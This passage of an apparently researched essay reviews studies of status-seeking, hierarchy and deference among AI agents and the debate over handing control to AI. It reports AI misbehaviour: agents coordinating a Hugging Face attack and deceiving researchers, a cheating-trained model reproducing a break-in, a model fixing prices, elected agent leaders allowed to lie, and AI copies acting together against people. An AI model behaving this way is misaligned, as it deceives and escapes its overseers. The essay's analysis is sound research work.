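| Real brands, with dates, fixed prices | 48% | 45% |
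| Invented brands, no dates | 18% | 19% |
| Invented brands, with dates | 29% | 33% |

The agents wanted status goods more when they went on dates. Rising prices did not drive this demand, which was even higher when prices stayed fixed. In a separate simulation, agents chose to make a large public donation 35% of the time with dates and 26% without. Their other options were a small anonymous donation or none.

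These results do not show that the agents wanted to be admired. The dates let other agents see what an agent owned, but they also let it see what the others owned. An agent that had just met someone with a Rolex might buy one because the watch was in its memory. Cross and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, in which agents treat what others do as a precedent and continue the pattern. They also write that the agents bought the goods to gain approval, but the experiment cannot show this. A better test would let agents see others' goods while knowing that nobody would see theirs.

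The set-up also required the agents to describe their own character before each decision and work out how someone like that would behave in the circumstances. Their behaviour changed when they were given different characters. Agents with personas from Kerala in India chose green for a social media banner more than 70% of the time, while the Los Angeles agents' choices varied widely. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found something similar with Gemma-3-27B, the model used for all of Cross and colleagues' agents. Its preferences among 500 tasks shifted measurably when researchers asked it to play different people.

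The brands were invented, so the agents could not simply have memorised which names are prestigious. But the advertisements and prices resembled those of real luxury goods, so a model that knew how luxury is sold could still recognise the brands as luxury brands. The simplest explanation is that the agents played status-conscious people well. This could still matter outside a simulation, because if a company gives its agents human roles, they might also seek status as people do.

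### Telling a learned motive from a part

A model's wish for status may belong only to a role it is playing, as an actor playing Macbeth wants the crown only until the play ends. We can test this by changing the model's role and checking whether the wish remains.

| Change | If the model itself has learned to want status | If it is playing a status-conscious character |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the description of the character | It still seeks status | It mostly stops |
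| Ask it to play a hermit who avoids attention | It still seeks status where the role leaves room | It stops |
| Offer an unfamiliar route to rank, with no luxury goods or job titles | It works out the route and takes it | It mostly ignores the route |
| Make status cost it a better result on its task | It sometimes pays the cost in any role | It pays only when the character would |

Hiding a model's choices from others gives limited evidence about whether it wants admiration. A model that wants admiration should lose interest when nobody is watching, but so should a model that is accurately imitating someone who wants it.

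The difference between acting out a wish for status and having one also shrinks if the status-seeking character is the default. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a model may score low on a trait as an ordinary assistant and high when a user requests it. The model can act out a trait that appears only on request, but an assistant that sought status in every conversation, without being asked, would in practice have the motive.

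Asking a model what it wants may not reveal whether it seeks status. Yudkowsky (2026), in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, argues that the part of a current model that talks to users does not seem to control the part that does the work. He compares the talking part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who seems to have sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Yudkowsky relies on his own observations of two models and on the Hugging Face break-in, so his claim is still a hypothesis. If he is right, how modest or boastful an assistant sounds may not show whether the system seeks status when it acts.

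#### How far character training carries over

Evidence is mixed on how well training a wish for status out of the assistant would carry over to new situations. Some effects of training spread widely. Zhong's models gave largely consistent answers across different questions, and the Claude model that Anthropic trained in a way that encouraged cheating later reproduced a simplified break-in. But good values can fail to carry over. Claude Fable 5 fixed prices in a simulation after calling price-fixing unethical. *LLM Persona Unlearning* raises another difficulty, which is that a developer who tests only the default assistant could miss a character that a different prompt would bring back.

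Measuring a trait during training would give earlier warning than testing the finished model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could apply it to status-seeking by recording how often a model accepts a worse result to get more credit, and checking whether rewards for approval make it do so more often.

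## Rank and influence among interacting AI agents

A group of AI agents can form a hierarchy even if none of them wants status. Researchers have looked for rank among agents in simple games, in simulated villages and on a social network built for AI, but these studies do not all measure the same thing. A stable pattern of who gives way to whom is enough to show rank, and an agent changing its answer to match another's can show deference. Showing that an agent wants rank takes stronger evidence, such as the agent giving up a better result to rise.

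### Ranks among equal agents

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 separate populations of six agents on the game Chicken, using payoffs from an earlier explanation of why animals settle into ranks. In each round, a program paired the agents at random. Each agent saw only its opponent's number, chose hawk or dove, and learned from the points it received. Every agent had its own neural network, and none got a reward for rank.

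The pairs settled into fixed roles, with one agent playing hawk and the other dove. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, and none appeared more than three times. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which one agent dominates a second, which dominates a third, which dominates the first.

Which agent ranked highest seems to have been luck. Six agents can be ranked in 720 ways. The roughly 283 populations without cycles produced 231 different rankings, close to the 234 or so expected if every ranking were equally likely.

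Cycles were much rarer than luck would produce, though. Of the hierarchies that appeared, 93% formed a straight line from top to bottom, compared with about 2% if a coin toss had decided each of the 15 pairs. This is probably because each agent used the same network against every opponent, so learning to play hawk against one would make it a little bolder against the others, much like the winner effect in animals.

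Rachum and colleagues also varied how often an opponent's identifying number was replaced with a random one, from never to always. The more reliably agents could identify their opponents, the more clearly one member of each pair dominated the other. An agent has to tell its opponents apart to give way to some and stand its ground against the rest.

Once a hierarchy existed, newcomers learned it. The researchers put a few trained agents in a group with untrained ones and gave each untrained agent the number of a trained agent left behind. The trained agents kept playing hawk against the numbers they had dominated, so a newcomer with one of those numbers lost 10 points whenever it played hawk too. With two trained agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' ranks among themselves typically matched the old hierarchy in about 80% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. A hierarchy that arose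 by luck could therefore persist after most of its original members had been replaced.

Rachum and colleagues point out similarities between their agents' hierarchies and those of hens and mice. The resemblance to mice is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the agents' learning rate to make the match as close as possible.

This is a clear case of rank, specifically dominance, since subordinates gave way to avoid a damaging fight. But it isn't evidence that the agents wanted rank for its own sake. In a hierarchy without cycles, the top agent earns 5 points per meeting and the bottom agent loses 2, so an agent that cares only about points has a reason to rise. Rachum and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for high rank in later work. That would help separate the two motives, because an agent that wanted only points should give up the top position once the penalty exceeded the points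 it gained there.

The agents were also equally able, so the experiment does not test the effect of greater competence. Fighting is the only skill in Chicken, so testing a useful skill would require something like the vervets' food container, which only the skilled agent could open.

### Senior and junior copies of a model

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, tested whether a label would make one language model defer to another. Barkett adapted a 1972 experiment in which airmen judged whether a pattern contained more black or white. The airmen were more willing to change their minds if they believed their partner was an officer, although military rank has nothing to do with judging patterns.

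In Barkett's version, two models read the same film review and each rated how positive it was, from 0 to 1. Each then received a description of its partner, saw both ratings, and could revise its own. Barkett counted a model as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's by more than 0.01. Some pairs were two copies of GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, and others paired it with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older, less capable model. Each row of the table covers about 500 pairs.

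| Pair | Labels | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | Equal | 42% | 44% |
| Two copies of GPT-4.1-nano | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | None | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-3.5-turbo | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |

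The labels clearly affected how two copies of the same model treated each other, but besides calling one the "senior expert and team leader," they specified whose judgment should carry more weight. In a pilot that listed only credentials and experience, the gap between the two copies was 6 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The junior model may therefore have been following an instruction more than deferring to an expert. This is consistent with the earlier finding that a user's claim to expertise hardly affects how often models agree with the user.

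Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweighed the labels, because the senior label had no effect when the weaker model received it. The table does not support this well. Without labels, the two unequal models deferred equally often, so a difference in ability did not by itself produce any ranking. Each model saw only a single number from its partner, so it had little chance to notice the difference. GPT-4.1-nano also deferred much more often to the weaker model than to a copy of itself, the opposite of what we would expect if it were responding to ability.

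The way Barkett counted deference may explain this. Two copies of a model probably often gave the same rating, and a model can't move towards a rating it already shares. Different models would disagree more often, so each would have more chances to defer.

GPT-3.5-turbo may have ignored the labels, since it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials regardless of them. GPT-4.1-nano deferred less when told it was senior, but may have had little room to defer more when told it was junior. These possibilities could explain why the labels failed without either model knowing which of them was more capable.

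Newer models might behave quite differently, and no reputation could develop because each pair had only one exchange. The experiment shows deference to an assigned role but not status-seeking, because neither model gained anything when its partner deferred, and neither could do anything to become senior. It does reveal a practical risk of overconfidence, since a developer who names one agent team leader may make that agent less willing to accept even useful corrections.

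### Authority in simulated societies

In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents, none of whom held office. There were two clans of six agents each, and six agents without families. Over 30 rounds, the agents discussed how to divide the work of producing three goods, and could propose work plans for themselves and one another. Each agent then made its own decision. The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely the others' final plans matched its proposals.

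Authority stayed unequal throughout. Agents that made more proposals had much more authority, while richer agents and those that gave more elaborate speeches had no clear advantage. This resembles the human groups in which forceful people took charge because they spoke first and nobody objected.

However, part of the link between proposals and authority comes from the definition, because an agent that proposed nothing to others automatically scored zero. The measure also can't distinguish influence from a good guess. If an agent advises a villager to keep producing what the villager already produces best, and the villager does, this counts as authority. Such guesses would have been easy, because nearly all the agents soon specialised.

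The prompts also encouraged political behaviour. When planning the next round, each agent was told it was "a strategic social agent", received a record of its allies and adversaries, and had to say whom it would target or engage. After each round, it rated how far others' actions showed respect or were attempts to assert power. On the persona-selection view, such prompts could bring out a political character that the model was already able to play.

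Ji and colleagues tested the effect of their additions by removing the parts of the program that handled emotion, moral judgment and social identity. Average authority fell by 70% with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, and by 39% with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite. They take this as evidence that the social structure depends on their design and does not come from the models alone. That is probably right, but then we should not expect the same structure among agents without those additions. The results for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini are identical on all four numerical measures, which would be very unlikely for separate models, so it is safer not to count them as independent confirmation.

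The village does not test the effect of a competence advantage, since every agent began with the same total skill. It also does not test whether agents wanted authority, because they never had to choose between authority and producing more.

#### Elected leaders

In another simulation, described in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026), LLM agents shared a resource that partly grew back after each harvest. Each agent gained by taking more, but if they took too much, the resource would run out and the simulation would end. In each cycle, four candidates proposed policies and the other agents elected one candidate as leader. All the agents then decided privately how much to harvest, and discussed the result.

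Elected leadership raised the groups' welfare score by 55% and their survival time by 129%. The most successful candidates had been prompted to value the group's reward. Influence in the discussions remained widely spread even when a group had an elected leader.

This suggests that models can follow a leader they have chosen, and that they prefer one who seems to serve the group. It provides little evidence about ambition, because the researchers picked the candidates and wrote their motives. In another simulation that Faulkner and colleagues discuss, less altruistic leaders were better at keeping a colony alive, possibly because they were better at pressing others to contribute. The kind of leader that helps a group may therefore depend on whether the group needs persuasion or enforcement more.

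The elected leader's one means of getting control was that it alone saw the true harvest figures before reporting them to the group. In some versions it was allowed to lie about them. But it faced a new election every cycle, and its rivals could criticise it once the earlier figures became available. The conditions that help people keep a leader in check can evidently be built into a group of agents. Removing the elections halfway through an experiment could show whether leaders then behave differently.

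### Influence without dominance

An agent might also gain influence by listening. *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared models that tend to press their views with models that tend to accommodate others. The researchers first gave each model a questionnaire about situations such as negotiating and speaking in public. The models' average scores ranged from 86.0 to 94.6, with higher scores meaning more persuasive. Human participants generally scored lower than the models, so "compliant" here means compliant relative to other models.

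The models then played Werewolf, a game in which two of eight players are secretly werewolves and kill a player each night. During the day, everyone discusses who the werewolves might be and votes to remove a suspect. The other players win by removing both werewolves, so they need to persuade one another and judge whom to believe.

When the researchers assigned roles at random, the more compliant models won 54% to 57% of their games and the more persuasive ones won 40% to 51%. The compliant models also identified other players' roles more accurately. They may have made better use of what other players said, but weaker reasoning among the persuasive models could also explain some of the difference. GPT-3.5, one of the oldest models, scored towards the persuasive end.

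Compliance also seemed to help werewolves hide. Werewolves won 45% of games in two line-ups where more compliant models played the role, and 10% in two where persuasive models did. However, each line-up played only 20 games, and the results depended heavily on the opponents. The published accuracy figures imply that the two most compliant model families were also the werewolves in another line-up, where they won only 20% of games. Across all six line-ups, the more compliant models won about 37% of their games as werewolves and the more persuasive ones about 15%, a smaller gap than in the four line-ups above.

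An agent can win at Werewolf without having rank, and the researchers did not measure whose opinion changed the votes. The result matters mainly for detecting bad intentions. He and colleagues warn that testers may notice a harmful goal more easily in a pushy model than in an agreeable one.

### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and give upvotes, while people are supposed only to watch. The site looks like a good place to see whether agents tend to form hierarchies without a researcher asking them to.

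The first studies of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, seem to disagree about whether the agents form a hierarchy. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found extreme inequality in the first 12 days. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. The Gini coefficient, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.992 for upvotes but only 0.601 for posts written. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (Hou and Ji, 2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all comments and replies. But *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found no lasting group of influential agents. It ranked accounts each day with PageRank, a score that gives more weight to attention from accounts that themselves receive attention. The top accounts' share fell sharply after the first few days, and the accounts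 at the top kept changing.

These findings can all be true. For example, a site could have 1,000 accounts, with a different one writing a popular post each day for ten days. Each popular post gets 1,000 upvotes, and each of the 990 accounts without one gets a single upvote over the whole period. After ten days, 1% of the accounts hold 91% of the upvotes, but none has led for more than one day. The totals could be the same if the same ten accounts led every day, so they don't show whether the leaders change.

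The studies also define the elite differently. Li and colleagues measured the share held by at most ten accounts, which tends to shrink as thousands of others join. The top tenth of accounts in Hou and Ji's data includes more than 1,700 agents. That many agents could receive half the attention without any of them being a leader.

In the data of Price and colleagues, the quarter of posting accounts that arrived earliest averaged 1,692 upvotes each, and the quarter that arrived last averaged 1.9. The medians were 21 and 1, so a few very popular accounts explain much of the difference but not all of it. Early popularity may have attracted more votes, as it did for Marta the potter. But early accounts also had more days to collect votes and fewer rivals, and Price and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right.

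#### Reputation and deference

Moltbook also gives each account a reputation score, called karma. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki et al., 2026) found a correlation of 0.43 between karma and number of followers in a sample of only 3,050 posts, and interpreted this as a sign that agents trust accounts with a good record. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) collected 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found a correlation of 0.001. Karma was also almost unrelated to how active an account was. The account with the most karma had about 235,000 points and only four posts, and the paper concludes that such accounts did not earn their karma by taking part.

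Even an earned reputation would not show that other agents deferred to its holder. Li and colleagues tested for deference by comparing an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post. The later posts were no more similar to that post than expected by chance. Agents responded to one another's posts but showed little sign of the copying that leads to prestige among people.

Li and colleagues also provide the closest thing to a test of whether agents want status. They checked whether each agent's later posts became more like its popular posts and less like its unpopular ones, as they should if the agent wanted admiration. The posts did not change in this way, in either subject or wording. This counts against a strong and effective desire for upvotes, but an agent might want upvotes and fail to check its scores, or not know how to use them.

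Another of their tests is less informative. They published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts, and only one drew valid recommendations. They take this to mean that the agents have no shared idea of who matters. But 30 of the 45 posts received no comments, and Zerhoudi and colleagues found that about 60% of all Moltbook posts receive none, so most of the silence was normal for the site.

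#### How much of the behaviour is the agents' own

People control much of what happens on Moltbook. Hou and Ji note that people write the agents' prompts and goals, which makes the site a mixture of human and AI behaviour. People may also run some accounts themselves. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report that described a security flaw and suggested the site had little or no way to check whether an agent or a person was running an account. An account could therefore be popular because its agent has a clever owner, or because a person writes its posts.

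Moltbook also gives agents a checklist of instructions, which a typical agent downloads and works through about every 30 minutes. Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of these instructions to track how agents' behaviour changed when the site edited them. New limits on posting had immediate effects, but general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had little effect until the site made it a step in the checklist. Votes on Moltbook may therefore reflect the wording of the instructions more than agents' opinions of one another.

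This weakens both the unequal upvotes as evidence that agents naturally form hierarchies and the lack of lasting leaders as evidence that they can't. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91% of authors never returned to comment on their own posts, and that only 3.3% of the links between agents ran in both directions, compared with 22% on Twitter. Agents that seldom deal with each other twice have little chance to learn whom to fear or respect. The agents playing Chicken formed hierarchies when they met the same opponents repeatedly and could recognise them.

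Companies' own agents may work together more closely than strangers on Moltbook do, but agents can cooperate successfully without a leader. OpenAI agents coordinated on a public wiki in 2026, but this alone does not show that any of them led, because an agent can follow the instructions on a wiki page regardless of which agent wrote them. A leader would be an agent whose edits the others kept and acted on more often than equally good edits by anyone else. If that agent also resisted replacing its own version with a better one, its behavior would begin to look like status-seeking.

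## Whether people's deference to AI would stay voluntary

An AI agent can gain influence when people hand it decisions one at a time, even if it never leads other agents or threatens anyone. A hospital might let a system read its X-rays, then plan its operations, then choose which patients to admit. The hospital could take each step freely and for good reasons, and still find later that it can't take back control of those decisions.

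### Following a better adviser, even when it is wrong

Suppose a doctor and an AI system each judge whether a patient has a disease. The doctor is right 80% of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the system's. When they disagree, she can follow the system or overrule it. Overruling improves her results only if she is much more likely to do it when the system is wrong than when it is right.

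| How often the system is right | How often they disagree | Disagreements in which the system is right | Times likelier she must be to overrule it when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 32% | 50% | 1 |
| 90% | 26% | 69% | 2.25 |
| 99% | 21% | 96% | 25 |
| 99.9% | 20% | 99.6% | 250 |

If the system is right 99% of the time, a doctor who always follows it makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of the 200 she would make alone. In 8 of those 10 cases, she gives up a first answer that was right. She would still be unwise to trust herself more, unless she could spot the system's errors extremely well. So a doctor who follows wrong advice may be sticking to a policy that reduces her mistakes overall, rather than showing laziness or awe.

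The calculation leaves out that real doctors may have information the system lacks, for example that a patient is lying about how much he drinks. But real doctors also have to estimate the figure in the first column. People trust sycophantic models more than they should, so a system that tends to agree with a doctor's first guess may seem more accurate than it is. A good record on ordinary cases is also weak evidence about a rare case in which the system has something to gain by misleading the doctor.

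### Prestige or reliance on a tool

People don't grant rank to a calculator, however often it is right. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a calculator does the arithmetic but leaves a person to decide when arithmetic is useful, whereas AI systems can increasingly do both. An accountant who checks her sums by machine is using a tool, but if she lets an AI system choose which companies to audit, the system influences what the firm does, and this kind of influence matters for rank.

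Some of the ways people treat AI already look like prestige. People seek out those they admire, and Kulveit and colleagues note that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends. Admired people also have influence outside their expertise. In Fijian villages, for example, the best yam growers also had influence on questions about fishing. Researchers could test for this by asking whether patients who trust a system's diagnoses also take its advice on subjects where it is known to be poor. If they do, they are granting it something like prestige rather than just using it as a medical tool.

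Deference to AI differs from deference to a human expert. A young hunter defers to an expert to learn from him and may eventually stop needing him, whereas someone who lets an AI system do the work may learn nothing and need it more each year. The young hunter also gives gifts to the expert himself, while the AI user pays a subscription to a company.

### The conditions for voluntary deference

In small societies, deference to a skilled person tends to stay voluntary when followers can leave, find another expert, act together against him or withhold something he needs. Each of these protections applies differently to AI.

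#### Leaving

A person can easily stop deferring to AI by closing the program and deciding for herself, but a company whose rivals keep using AI has more to lose by stopping. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI systems more control. Suppose companies that have handed over control hold a tenth of a market and grow by 20% a year, while the rest grow by 5%. The first group would hold 30% of the market after ten years and 62% after twenty, even if no company changed its policy.

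It also becomes harder over time to stop relying on AI. Once people expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to train for it, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this can begin before AI is able to do the task. A hospital that treats 100 patients a day with an AI system and 80 without it can still give the system up. If the hospital then stops hiring doctors who can diagnose unaided, it might manage only 30 without the system ten years later. Whoever controls the system can then demand far more in return for it, as a skilled hunter could from a family with nowhere else to camp. For now, the company selling the system controls it, so the hospital may lose independence to other people before it loses any to AI.

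#### Finding another expert

A hospital can switch between capable AI systems sold by several companies. This competition limits what any one supplier can demand, but switching from one AI to another does not return the decision to a person. The hospital must also be able to tell which system is better, and that gets harder as the systems' abilities further exceed those of its doctors. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who review the decisions of AI systems in government may come to need more AI to do it.

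Copies of one AI system are no use as rivals. When two human doctors disagree, the disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong. If a thousand hospitals use copies of the same system, the copies will tend to make the same mistake, so there will be no disagreement to reveal it.

#### Acting together

Foragers could remove a bully because several people together were stronger than any one man. A widely used AI system is more like a crowd than one man. Its copies can exchange messages quickly, and because they have the same parameters, each may easily predict what the others will do. They might therefore not have to worry, as human rebels do, about acting alone. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes the July attack on Hugging Face as the coordinated work of hundreds of agents, and reports Hinton's account that the agents worked out how to collaborate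 and then conspired to deceive researchers about what they had done.

People might meanwhile find it harder to act together. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to select more and more of the news people see. They also warn that a government with capable enough AI could predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

But people have two advantages over AI that no forager had over a chief. They own the data centres and can cut the power, and they can retrain a system to behave differently, whereas a chief's followers had to accept the motives he had. These advantages are the best reason to expect that deference to AI will remain voluntary.

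This control works only if the people who have it are willing to use it. A company that earns billions from a system has a strong reason to leave it running, and so do the hospitals whose patients depend on it. Most people have no access to the switch, though they can affect the hardware indirectly by opposing data centres. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 57% of Americans opposed the construction of a data centre in their community and only 14% were comfortable with one nearby. Some opponents were probably thinking of their electricity bills, since 77% worried that data centres would raise them, but they could still form a coalition with people who had other reasons.

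#### Being needed

AI systems need people to make chips, generate electricity and repair data centres. But rulers have often compelled labour they needed, and capable robots could eventually do this work. Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about how much companies and governments depend on ordinary people.

### How influence given freely could become permanent

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their societies without any AI seeking power. They say economies, governments and cultures serve human interests fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers and officials, and even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues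 think people underestimate this dependence because nobody has seen a society without it.

If AI did most of the work, governments would depend less on their citizens. Governments that live on oil revenue need little tax from citizens, so they can give them less attention and use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could likewise give less attention to nearly everyone.

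Trying to repair one part of the system can weaken another. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, those people can buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. That dependence gives the state more power over them when they have lost some of their influence over it. Meanwhile, companies that profit from AI can spend some of that profit on influencing laws and public opinion.

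This may not feel like a loss at first. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete. Workers who judged the change by their pay would get no warning until late. Each AI system might follow its instructions throughout, so training individual systems to obey would not prevent the outcome. AI would gain rank without dominance or status-seeking, as those terms are used for people and animals.

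#### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that the argument leaves out conflict. In the feedback loops that Kulveit and colleagues describe, each loss of influence leads to further losses, and none provokes a reaction strong enough to slow the process. Jedlička finds this implausible because societies notice large changes and fight over them. He borrows an image from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which an invention opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

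Kulveit and colleagues had considered whether people would notice the process and coordinate to stop it. They answered "not necessarily", because the same pressures act on companies, states and culture at once. They also want researchers to measure, for example, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, so that people notice sooner. But Jedlička is right that opponents barely appear in their account, and the survey on data centres suggests there would be many.

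The harder problem for Jedlička is timing. Resistance can change the outcome if it comes while institutions still depend on the people resisting. A strike, for example, puts much less pressure on an employer who could easily replace the strikers with software. If people wait until they have clearly lost influence, they may have little left to resist with. Jedlička also expects the conflict to cause harm, and thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause some of the worst disruption before any such AI exists.

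LeCun's recent case against takeover fears does not answer this argument, because Kulveit and colleagues also assume that AI will improve gradually and in many fields. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that at an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun called an AI takeover science fiction. He said that AI improves gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity. That is a reasonable argument against a sudden coup.

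### Building in care or submission

If people can't rely on their own power, they have to rely on AI systems' motives. Hinton openly takes this approach when he proposes giving AI something like a maternal instinct. According to *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025), he expects any smart AI to develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and calls a mother and her baby "the only model we have" for controlling something more intelligent.

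A baby has none of the protections that followers had in small societies. It can't leave, find another mother, join forces with other babies or refuse to work. Its safety depends on what its mother wants. Hinton expects a maternal instinct in AI to last, since most systems that cared about people would not want to lose it and let people die. This is the familiar argument that agents protect their goals, but here it is reassuring only if developers get the motive right, because a system with a slightly wrong motive would have the same reason to protect it.

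The baby also has less control than Hinton's comparison suggests. It can get its mother out of bed at night, but she decides where they live. Hinton seems to accept this in his later remarks. Ma reports his view in September 2026 that a "very benevolent" superintelligent AI would push people aside only when its mission required it, but that an AI so much smarter than people would often take control simply to get things done. An AI with maternal instincts might therefore keep people safe without leaving them in charge.

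LeCun wants AI systems built to submit to people, so that people stay in charge. His other main guardrail is empathy, according to TechSpot, and The Decoder lists some simpler rules he would add, such as not swinging an arm near people while holding a kitchen knife. He assumes that engineers can make these motives reliable, and that a submissive system would then be harmless even if it were more capable than people. Futurism quotes him as saying that political, business and military leaders often have advisers smarter than themselves.

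Those leaders have other protections, though. A minister can dismiss an adviser or ask a second one, and can usually follow the argument once someone explains it. The adviser also needs the salary. A much larger gap in ability would weaken most of these protections, and people would have to rely almost entirely on the built-in submission.

LeCun's two guardrails, submission and empathy, can also conflict. If a general ordered a system to bomb a town, a submissive system would obey and an empathetic one would refuse. Putting submission first gives enormous power to whoever issues the orders, while putting empathy first gives the system the final say and brings LeCun's position closer to Hinton's. LeCun also notes that parental instincts lead people to protect helpless animals of other species, even some they might otherwise eat. But people do this very unevenly, and their kindness to pets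 has done little to protect cattle.

### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies have since argued publicly about how much people should hand over to AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 and published a version of it in November as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026). He said the industry had largely accepted a future in which AI takes increasing control of companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying people agree on this because they "share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good.

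In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone building AI at a large laboratory tells the writer Ruxandra Teslo in San Francisco that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI is not his preferred outcome, but that he sees no other option and fears extinction more. Such beliefs can be self-fulfilling. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Engineers who think a handover is inevitable have little reason to build anything that would prevent one.

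In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe people will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The supporting argument, which resembles the doctor's calculation, is that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are clearly safer than human drivers, and that the same applies to any decision where AI saves more lives. Mills quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that there will be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

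Rivals objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Castro reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Elon Musk expects that once superintelligence arrives, people will become "like pet Labradors", which can live very well but decide almost nothing.

Amodei answered the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and compared rule by AI to autocracy, which he said would be wrong even if it were more efficient. He distinguished letting AI govern from letting it finish a task on its own, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control while building much the same products as everyone else.

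His distinction works for a single car or a single drug, but less well for thousands of tasks together. A hospital that has handed over scheduling, purchasing and diagnosis has handed over most of its management without ever voting to be governed by AI. Amodei assumes that democratic institutions will keep enough power to reclaim what people have delegated, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt this. A more useful test for each decision is whether people could still take it back. A city can easily give up self-driving taxis while plenty of residents can drive, but less easily once nobody has held a licence for thirty years.

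Some readers don't believe Amodei's denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from his writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements, but thinks neither Anthropic nor its critics have a workable alternative.

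The most concrete alternative Mowshowitz discusses is from the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who would use AI systems to monitor other AI systems and keep well-behaved ones far enough ahead that badly behaved ones never become capable enough to endanger the world. The plan would work only if developers can tell which systems have good motives and the balance of power between systems stays favourable. Mowshowitz says it would also need a limit on how fast AI improves, which Barak does not know how to set. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids a handover and is less likely to fail than a handover would be, which is not to build superintelligent AI.
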